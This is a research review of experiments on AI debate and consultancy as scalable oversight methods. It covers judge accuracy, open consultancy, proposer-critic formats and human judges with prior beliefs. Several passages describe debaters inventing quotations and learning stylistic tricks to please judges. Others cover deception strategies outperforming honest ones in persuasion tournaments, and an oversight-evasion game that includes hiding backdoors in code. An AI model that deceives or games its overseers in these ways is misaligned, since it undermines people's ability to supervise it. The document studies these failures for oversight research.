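The experiments with student debaters left open how much the arguments added to the quotations. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Debaters could use only quotations, only arguments without quotations, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy. So adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side on average. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because people find debates that include them more natural to read.

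This makes it hard to credit the result to argument and rebuttal. GPT-4-Turbo also judged about as well after one round of debate as after six, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after the second. Human judges may benefit more from the arguments, but 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

The skill ratings probably also reflect how well a model finds and copies evidence. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters more often invented theirs. A model that reads the story well can find the decisive passage if it is defending the right answer, but there may be no such passage for the wrong one. This would explain why judges choose the right answer more often when the debaters are more skilled, but only if the judges know which quotations are real.

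Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct. They expect useful debates in any field to rest on evidence that can be checked, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. The finding therefore applies only to questions where such evidence exists and is short enough to show.

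### The two baselines

Hiding the story leaves debate a lot of room to improve the judge's accuracy. With neither the story nor a debate, the model judge was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. With the story alone, the same judge was right 92.5% of the time, so a debate could have added at most 7.5 points. The study has no condition in which the judge sees both the story and the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the low starting point as a reason model judges gained more here than in its own experiments, where nothing was hidden.

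The team first tried ordinary test questions with no hidden text. On nine of ten benchmarks, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. The weaker Claude 2 did not improve with help from GPT-4 debaters either. Khan and colleagues argue that a judge who already knows the subject can ignore the debate, and that the weaker models of the time were too poor at weighing arguments to benefit from one. They recommended trying again with better models. On this view, hiding the text made it possible to get a measurable effect from the models available, and the study does not show whether debate helps a judge whose disadvantage is weaker reasoning.

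Consultancy was an easy baseline to beat when the judge was a model. GPT-4-Turbo scored 54%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by believing every consultant. It accepted right consultants only eight percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 56 points for human judges, who scored 78%. Much of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with the model judge therefore reflects how readily that judge believed a single consultant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar weakness in GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, which both became much less accurate when a consultant argued for the wrong answer.

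The human results are a better test, and debate still beat consultancy by ten points, as it had with student debaters. As in that experiment, judges in consultancy usually erred because they could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues defend averaging over right and wrong consultants by arguing that a judge cannot know which kind it faces. But they did not test open consultancy, which would probably have been much harder to beat, since GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story.

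### How far best-of-N pushes a debater

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments that the model already produces. If an argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a single sample, it has at most a 16-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen from 16 samples. A quantilizer limits rare actions in the same way. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update can make a rare but effective trick more likely until the model uses it all the time. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings stopped improving beyond 16 samples, though the researchers had changed a sampling setting for the larger number of samples.

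Most of the variation in skill came from the choice of model, and GPT-4-Turbo differs from GPT-3.5-Turbo in much more than persuasiveness, so the trend across all 20 debaters could partly mean that better readers make better debaters. But accuracy also rose with best-of-N when the model stayed the same, so differences between models don't fully explain the trend. The trend was weaker when a model other than the judge chose the arguments.

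Members of the team have defended best-of-N as a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of reinforcement learning, though they agree that real training would apply much more pressure. Radhakrishnan used it for the same purpose. But in the Anthropic runs that did include reinforcement learning, there was no clear link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and the debaters learned a stylistic trick for pleasing the judge. Those debates had a single round and used different questions, so they do not directly contradict the later result, but they suggest that it may not hold after training. Later researchers tested this possibility with self-play.

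The debaters' honesty training is another reason for caution, because they would often concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge, which makes debate look more accurate than it is. Khan and colleagues rewrote the debaters' instructions many times to make concessions rarer, and chose tempting wrong answers partly for this reason. They also advised other researchers to improve debaters' ratings rather than judge accuracy, because a debater that concedes whenever it is wrong produces high judge accuracy but gets a poor rating. The debaters may still have been somewhat reluctant to defend wrong answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect its title describes on subjective questions, which have no known right answer. If the same is true of questions about stories, part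 of the advantage of right answers comes from the models' own beliefs, and a model trained to argue equally well for any answer would lose that part. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### Later checks on the trend

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, looked for the same trend using Qwen 2.5 models and QuALITY texts hidden from the judge. They improved the debaters' instructions instead of selecting individual arguments. They started with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rationality, flattery and deception, and held tournaments over 20 generations. In each generation they dropped the worse half of every family and had a model write variations on the rest.

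In a test with the smallest model, ratings and judge accuracy had a correlation of 0.892. But that test used only ten questions, and one of the seven strategy families was deliberately bad, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be among competent debaters. In a run with 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the tournament, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone.

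Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks and found that stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate. This trend appeared when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. On tasks without such a text, the debaters differed less in skill and the judge's accuracy varied less.

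## Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

A debater who has read a hidden story helps the judge mainly by quoting from it. When the judge can see the whole problem, such as a maths question or a piece of code, quoting adds no new information, so the debater has to help with the reasoning. It might point to the line where a calculation goes wrong, or name an input that makes a program fail. The judge could have found the mistake alone, but checking it is easier than finding it. This is closer to the prime-counting example, where the judge could have done the whole count with enough time.

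Problems that the judge sees in full are a harder test for debate, because the judge can try to solve them alone. Debate can add little if the judge usually succeeds, and it can't help if the judge is too weak to follow the arguments. In most of the unsuccessful tests that Khan and colleagues ran without a hidden text, GPT-4 judged copies of itself, so the debaters reasoned no better than the judge. Later researchers paired strong debaters with weaker judges.

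### Nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with consultancy and direct answering on nine sets of questions. They used 128 questions from each set and gave every question two possible answers.

| Type of task | Question sets | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY, BoolQ, GPQA with an article | The question, the answers and quotations from the text |
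| Text only, nothing hidden | MMLU, TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA, GPQA, GSM8K | Everything the debaters see |
| Text and images | MMMU | Everything the debaters see |

The tasks with nothing hidden include college-level questions on many subjects (MMLU), artificial logic problems (PrOntoQA) and school maths (GSM8K). GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, appears in one version where only the debaters can read an article that explains the answer, and in another where nobody can.

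Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models (Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). Each debate had three rounds. For every speech, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four drafts and picked the one it rated most persuasive. In the main experiment, the researchers assigned sides to both debaters and consultants.

Debate beat this form of consultancy on every type of task. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B. Every judge did even better when it could read the text, which suggests that a debate is a poor substitute for the evidence.

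When nothing was hidden, debate had no consistent advantage over direct answering on the text-only tasks:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, because they think Gemma 7B is too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters. For GPT-3.5, a difference as large as the one they found would appear by chance about 4% of the time if debate had no effect. That is weak evidence from one judge out of four. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

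One possible explanation is that judging a debate is unfamiliar to the models, which developers train mostly to answer questions. Kenton and colleagues suspect this and suggest training models to judge debates. Showing the judge up to six worked examples did not help, but a few examples are a much weaker intervention than training.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict also didn't improve its accuracy, and often reduced it. The researchers suggest that a weak judge who works through the problem pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. If so, these judges did best when they deferred to the debaters, which is worrying because debate relies on the judge to notice when a persuasive argument is wrong.

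A smaller replication used 100 GSM8K problems, four judge models and seven debater models, with one statement per side. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat direct answering.

### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

Khan and colleagues had found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues tested for the same trend using five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without the choice among four drafts. The debaters exchanged only opening statements, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged them.

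All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer. When a text was hidden from the judge, this advantage seemed to grow a little as the debaters got stronger. The earlier result depends on that growth. When nothing was hidden, the advantage was often larger but showed no clear trend. Choosing among four drafts made Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate, which Kenton and colleagues call a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. The maths replication found no link between persuasiveness and accuracy either.

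A judge who sees the whole problem relies less on what the debaters choose to show, which would explain why their skill matters less. The method may also have missed an effect of skill, because each debater gave only one opening statement and so could not respond to what the opponent said.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the strength of both sides. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", who supervises, and a "Houdini", who tries to escape supervision, and they plot each player's score against its general capability. In their debate game, modelled on the experiments at Google DeepMind, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis who argue about TruthfulQA questions. The judge's score rose with its general capability, while the debaters' scores stayed flat as theirs increased. They take this as a sign that a specialised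 overseer could stay effective against very persuasive systems. But they expected the debaters' scores to stay flat, because the debaters oppose each other. A more capable judge would also probably answer more TruthfulQA questions correctly without any debate. They tested three other games as well: Mafia, hiding a backdoor in code, and a wargame. For the same gap in strength between the two sides, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. The debate game also assumes that the debaters do not collude.

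### Letting the adviser choose a side

Assigned consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer, so the judge has an advantage over a consultancy judge even if the debate contains no useful argument.

In March 2024, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how people use AI systems, since developers ask a model for its best answer and then decide whether to reward it. Kenton and colleagues tested this baseline and added open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and an opponent has to defend the other.

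The experiment reused existing transcripts instead of running new debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 answered each question directly, and the experiment kept only the transcripts in which the consultant or the first debater happened to be defending that answer. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Open debate made them more sceptical, so they were much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Since most of the chosen answers were right, this could lower overall accuracy. When the text was hidden from them, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with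 both, and the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

A judge can catch more errors and still be less accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 80 of 84 | 14 of 16 | 82% | 15% |
| Open debate | 74 of 84 | 10 of 16 | 80% | 12% |

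If a model were trained with the judge's approval as its reward, open consultancy would reward 14 wrong answers and open debate would reward 10. Kenton and colleagues consider this difference more important than overall accuracy, because training on a judge's mistakes teaches the model to repeat them. But debate would also fail to reward six more right answers than consultancy. Whether debate is better overall depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which the experiment did not measure because it trained no models.

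Open consultancy is also flawed as a baseline, because a judge can score well by simply believing the model. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On their sample of GSM8K questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be over 90% accurate too. This would beat most oversight methods with a weak judge, even though OpenTrust involves no oversight. It works only because current models mostly try to give the right answer, and a future model might not.

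Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much a model gains by telling the truth. They run the same protocol twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Their agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers the same probability, so OpenTrust scores zero. In their experiment, they replaced the logarithms with a formula that works out to twice the gap between the two probabilities, which avoids infinite scores.

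They tested it on 100 GSM8K questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some debaters had a calculator, which the judge did not. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, direct answering 1.24, and consultancy only 0.28 to 0.37. The scores for direct answering and debate mean that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% when answering directly and 84% to 86% after a debate. This is a small gain on a small set of easy problems. As in the experiments at Google DeepMind, the number of turns made no significant difference. Sudhir and colleagues point out that, under the 2018 theory, extra turns should help only with harder classes of problem, so school maths may be too simple to show a benefit.

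Open consultancy tests whether an opponent improves the judge's verdicts on the answers that current models choose to give, while assigned consultancy tests what happens when a model argues for something false, which is the case that worries safety researchers. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, discussing the work of Kenton and colleagues, proposed an intermediate test that trains the consultant to be convincing, with a very slight incentive to be wrong. If the consultant still ended up honest, the judge's approval would be strongly rewarding honesty, and the result would not just reflect the model's earlier good behaviour.

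### When both answers are wrong

In most debate experiments, one of the two answers is right, so a judge can find it by rejecting the wrong one. But a real system may produce two wrong answers to a hard problem. Elasky and Nakasako tested debate in this situation in a February 2026 study. Their debaters wrote solutions to programming problems and to visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and the judge could approve both solutions, one or neither. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B.

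Debate was worse than open consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and better in one. Seeing a stronger model's solution helped the judge, but in nearly every case, adding arguments about the proposed solutions did not make it more accurate.

Debate did the most harm when both solutions were wrong. On the programming problems, the GPT-5-nano judge approved 30% of wrong solutions when it read no arguments, 39% when it read arguments from two separate consultants, and 90% when it read a debate between two models that had each written a solution. The researchers think that two debaters who confidently answer each other's objections make it seem that one of them must be right. The GPT-5 debaters were both right in 82% of the programming rounds, so this failure affected only a minority of rounds, but those are the rounds in which a supervisor most needs to notice a problem.

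Choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than consultancy on the puzzles, but the pattern reversed in two of the programming comparisons. Repairing flawed programming tasks raised the accuracy of verdicts by 20 to 25 percentage points, more than any change in the debate format. Of the 1,140 original tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Errors in the answer key can therefore hide effects of the size that debate researchers are looking for.

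### A proposer and a critic

A few months later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reported better results with a different format and mostly stronger models. They used a proposer-critic debate in which the critic may agree:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic examines it and decides whether to agree or disagree.
3. Both explain their positions and then speak once more. Neither can change sides.
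4. The judge, who can see the problem, the solution and the speeches, decides whether the solution is correct.

In the main baseline, open consultancy, the same proposer defends the same solution to the judge, but without a critic. Neither format requires anyone to defend an answer they consider wrong.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the earlier puzzles. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and a puzzle answer counts as correct only if every cell of the grid is right. They tested five pairs of models, with both models in a pair coming from the same developer. Copies of the stronger model debated, and the weaker model judged.

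### Macro-F1

The proposers were right more often than not, so a judge could score well by approving everything. To avoid rewarding this, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 measures how well a judge uses one label, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". For the label "correct",

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, b is the number of incorrect solutions it approves, and c is the number of correct solutions it rejects. The formula for "incorrect" is the same with the labels swapped.

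Suppose there are 60 correct and 40 incorrect solutions. These two invented judges have the same accuracy:

| | Accuracy | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 100 | 60% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Approves 36 correct and 16 incorrect solutions | 60% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Macro-F1 is much lower for the judge who never rejects anything, which is useful when the purpose is to stop training from rewarding errors.

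### Three pairs improved and two did not

The table gives each model's success rate when solving the problems alone and the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, when debate replaced open consultancy. The last column is explained below the table.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone: debater / judge | Change with debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
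| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Only the first three of these changes are statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points, a figure Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those larger gains may also depend on the wording.

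For the three pairs that improved, judges approved incorrect solutions 7.3 to 10.0 points less often, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. In the earlier Google DeepMind experiments, open debate had reduced one of these errors while increasing the other. The difference may arise because the critic here is allowed to agree, so it does not have to invent objections to a correct solution. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit there does not seem to come just from more computation.

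Elasky and colleagues infer that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at recognising correct solutions than the judge is when shown only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The critic was clearly better than the judge in the three pairs that improved. In the gpt-oss pair it was slightly worse, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. In all five pairs the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough to produce an improvement. The judge's own ability at the task did not predict the result either. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its programming problems and gained nothing significant.

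To test the condition about checking, the researchers reviewed the judges' written reasoning. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem for itself. In the pairs that improved, this share was high with or without a critic. In the other two pairs, it fell when a critic was present. It fell most for gpt-oss-20B, which mostly repeated what the two sides had said.

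Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the data can't show whether each is necessary. The type of task may also explain the results, since two of the three successes were on the puzzles and both failures were on code. The condition about the critic is plausible on its own, since a judge has little to learn from a critic that knows no more than it does. But developers can measure the critic's advantage only on problems with known answers. They would have to assume that it carries over to the problems they need debate for, where nobody knows the answer.

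It is also unclear how much the successful judges checked for themselves. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, but they could have reached that score by verifying the critic's claims or by accepting them. In a later discussion, the researchers reported that several of their judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and suggested that these judges were probably approving the critic's verdict most of the time. Questions that mislead a strong critic are probably harder for the judge too, so this comparison exaggerates how much the judges deferred. The judge and critic also came from the same model family and may share blind spots. A judge from a different developer might notice more of the critic's errors, or might understand its arguments less well.

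### One criticism was enough

Removing the second round of speeches made no measurable difference. For the three pairs that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with and without that round in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure for labelling answers, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides.

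In the 2018 analogy, this procedure stops at the second level, where one side offers a solution and the other offers one reply. Reaching PSPACE requires further rounds, which added nothing here. Longer debates may still be useful, since one failing input is often enough to expose a programming error, and these tasks may therefore give the proposer little to say in reply. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether rebuttals would help in training, where they might give the models more varied material to learn from.

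These debates are free-form. Speakers can raise any points they like, and no rule makes them narrow the dispute to one step, so a second round may just repeat the first in different words. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, every extra round narrows the dispute. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine free-form debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

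In June 2026, the researchers added three pairs on competition maths. Debate beat open consultancy for two of them, including the gpt-oss pair, which had not benefited on code. But the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's answer, compared with 0.682 in consultancy. The consultant's speeches had made the judge worse, so even open consultancy can be a weaker baseline than no argument at all. Debate only avoided that harm. This doesn't explain the original three successes, where debate also beat showing the judge the answer alone, by 15 to 19 points.

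### Is it still a debate?

When the researchers presented their work on LessWrong, a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of about 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random gets about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to approve solutions, debate could appear better just because its judges approve less often.

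The researchers agreed that this was a problem with their reporting, but calculated that it explained little of the gain. For the larger Qwen pair on code, random judges with the same approval rates would differ by only about one point. Debate also raised ordinary accuracy by 7.6 points for that pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude, which are substantial gains but smaller than the headline figures.

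The commenter also argued that a critic who is free to agree is part of a more elaborate grading system and not really a debater. Researchers should test opposed debaters, the commenter said, because the hope is that competition will expose a deceptive model. The researchers accepted that their format was not adversarial. They had let the critic choose whether to agree so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair, and they planned to train models under both cooperative and opposed rules. In the cooperative game, the two sides would compete only when they disagreed, and both would lose if they agreed on something wrong.

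The 2018 proposal also let both debaters give the same answer, but Irving and colleagues kept the reward zero-sum, so a debater who let an opponent's false claim pass would give up a chance to win. In the 2026 experiments, nobody trained the models to win, and the critic found errors because it was instructed to. The results therefore show that an able and willing critic can help a weak judge, but they don't show that competition would make a critic willing to point out errors.

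Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that competing in a debate rewards models for persuading the judge, which may not lead to the truth. They propose that the models work together to resolve their disagreements. This may produce better answers from cooperative models, but it loses the protection an opponent is supposed to provide against an uncooperative one.

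### A judge with a few fact-checks

A judge who can check a few facts falls between one who cannot see the text and one who sees the whole problem. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026), a forum post about a small experiment, reports that a few checks made judges worse, although more checking ought to help.

The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, with 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, with one copy arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The debaters could read the description. The judge could not, but could ask another model, the "oracle", whether the text supported a particular claim. The oracle could answer yes, no or "not addressed".

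| Checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from only 39.

The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them. The larger judge usually went wrong because the oracle gave it a bad answer. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but did not mention a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but said no, which made the honest debater look like a liar. The smaller judge more often checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

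The oracle's errors are partly a flaw of the experiment, and a better oracle might remove them. They also show how much a debate can depend on one check, as it does in the prime-counting game. A judge who can make only a few checks has to choose the right claim to test, whereas in that game the opponent's challenges determine which claim to test.

The results without any checks need some caution because the larger judge was right 98% of the time about worlds it had never read about. The experiment did not include direct answering, so it remains possible that the wording of the answers revealed which was right, or that the debaters were poor at defending false ones. When a judge is already almost always right, extra information from a fallible source can lower its accuracy much more than raise it.

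## Judges who already hold a belief

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people may believe what they want to hear. If judges reward the more welcome answer, training will push both debaters towards it, and an honest opponent who shows that it is false will lose. The experiments with hidden stories and invented worlds could not test this, because judges had little reason to prefer one answer to the other. They had no long-standing view, for example, on whether a fictional spy wanted a scapegoat. Two later studies therefore first asked judges what they believed, then measured how a debate changed their answers.

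### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman, Sheriff Issaka and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people had firm opinions. They surveyed 650 people online about it and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptical of those views. The judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

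Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions. Afterwards, they answered again. The model had reference sources to cite. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
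| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and by 4.7 for sceptics, and Rahman and colleagues emphasise on this basis that debate helped mainstream judges most. The 4.7-point gap is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the two groups' responses to the formats (p = 0.13).

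The two groups also started only about three points apart. A judge's general view of the pandemic therefore did little to predict whether that judge would get a particular claim right, so comparing the groups is a weak test of bias. Judges who were confident in a wrong answer are closer to the people Irving and colleagues had in mind. Among judges who began at least 70% confident and wrong, debate corrected 33% and consultancy 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among confident judges who began with the right answer, debate misled 13% and consultancy 27%.

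Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50% confidence.

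The researchers then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, told to answer as a person with a participant's demographic details and opinions on COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges. Rahman and colleagues see personas as a promising way to supervise advanced models.

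However, the personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like a person. Its verdicts matched people's in 66.1% of cases with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their errors were unrelated. The higher accuracy may be useful, but these personas are poor substitutes for people with the same opinions.

### Unfamiliar technology

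In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro, Denise Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). Each topic has a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of more specific statements that fit those beliefs.

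For example, someone who wrongly believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to accept that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In fact, it banned such flights. In the debate on this question, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist.

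The researchers collected 507 human judgements in five experiments. Each participant judged one question, and about half held the false general belief about its topic. Participants chose between the two specific statements, read three rounds of debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. They could not look anything up and, unlike the judges of the story debates, had no verified quotations.

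With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than with debate.

These groups were small, with 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve. The final accuracies differ by nine points, and by a simple test, a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Carro and colleagues did not report a test directly comparing the two formats for human judges.

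Judges who began with the false general belief improved, but most still ended up wrong. Of 45 such judges in the debate condition, 9 chose the true statement before the debate and 20 chose it afterwards. Accuracy among judges with this belief stayed below 50% in every format the researchers tried.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because people who answered the question under debate had a similar accuracy of 57.6%. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment doesn't establish that the benefit carries over.

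The beliefs in this study were also weak. Average confidence before the debate was 58%, not far above chance. The researchers wanted unfamiliar topics because they expected debate to help most when opinions are weak. Few people would mind learning that exoplanets exist, for example. The result is therefore better evidence about correcting misconceptions than about persuading people to accept something unwelcome.

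### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

Changes in overall accuracy depend heavily on how often judges were right to begin with, so a fairer comparison separates judges who started with the right answer from those who started with the wrong one. The shares below are calculated from the counts and percentages in the two papers.

| Judges and format | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right | Accuracy before and after |
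|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19, debate | 15% | 45% | 63% → 70% |
| People, COVID-19, consultancy | 31% | 46% | 61% → 60% |
| People, technology, debate | 11% | 35% | 41% → 58% |
| People, technology, consultancy | 44% | 41% | 51% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, technology, debate | 10% | 18% | 85% → 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, technology, consultancy | 14% | 23% | 84% → 77% |

In both studies with people, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did, but it misled far fewer people who were already right. This agrees with the earlier finding that an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest adviser. The results are less encouraging for the 2018 worry about judges who start out wrong.

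Debate changed the minds of 35% of those in the technology group who were wrong and only 11% of those who were right, so the group's low starting point doesn't fully explain its gain. A group that started at 50% correct and changed its answers at the same rates would have ended at about 62%.

The table also casts doubt on the contrast in the paper's title. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at about the same rate as people did. Its accuracy fell (p = .068) mostly because it started with many more right answers. Even if it had corrected its wrong answers at the same rate as people, its accuracy would still have dropped from 85% to between 81% and 82%.

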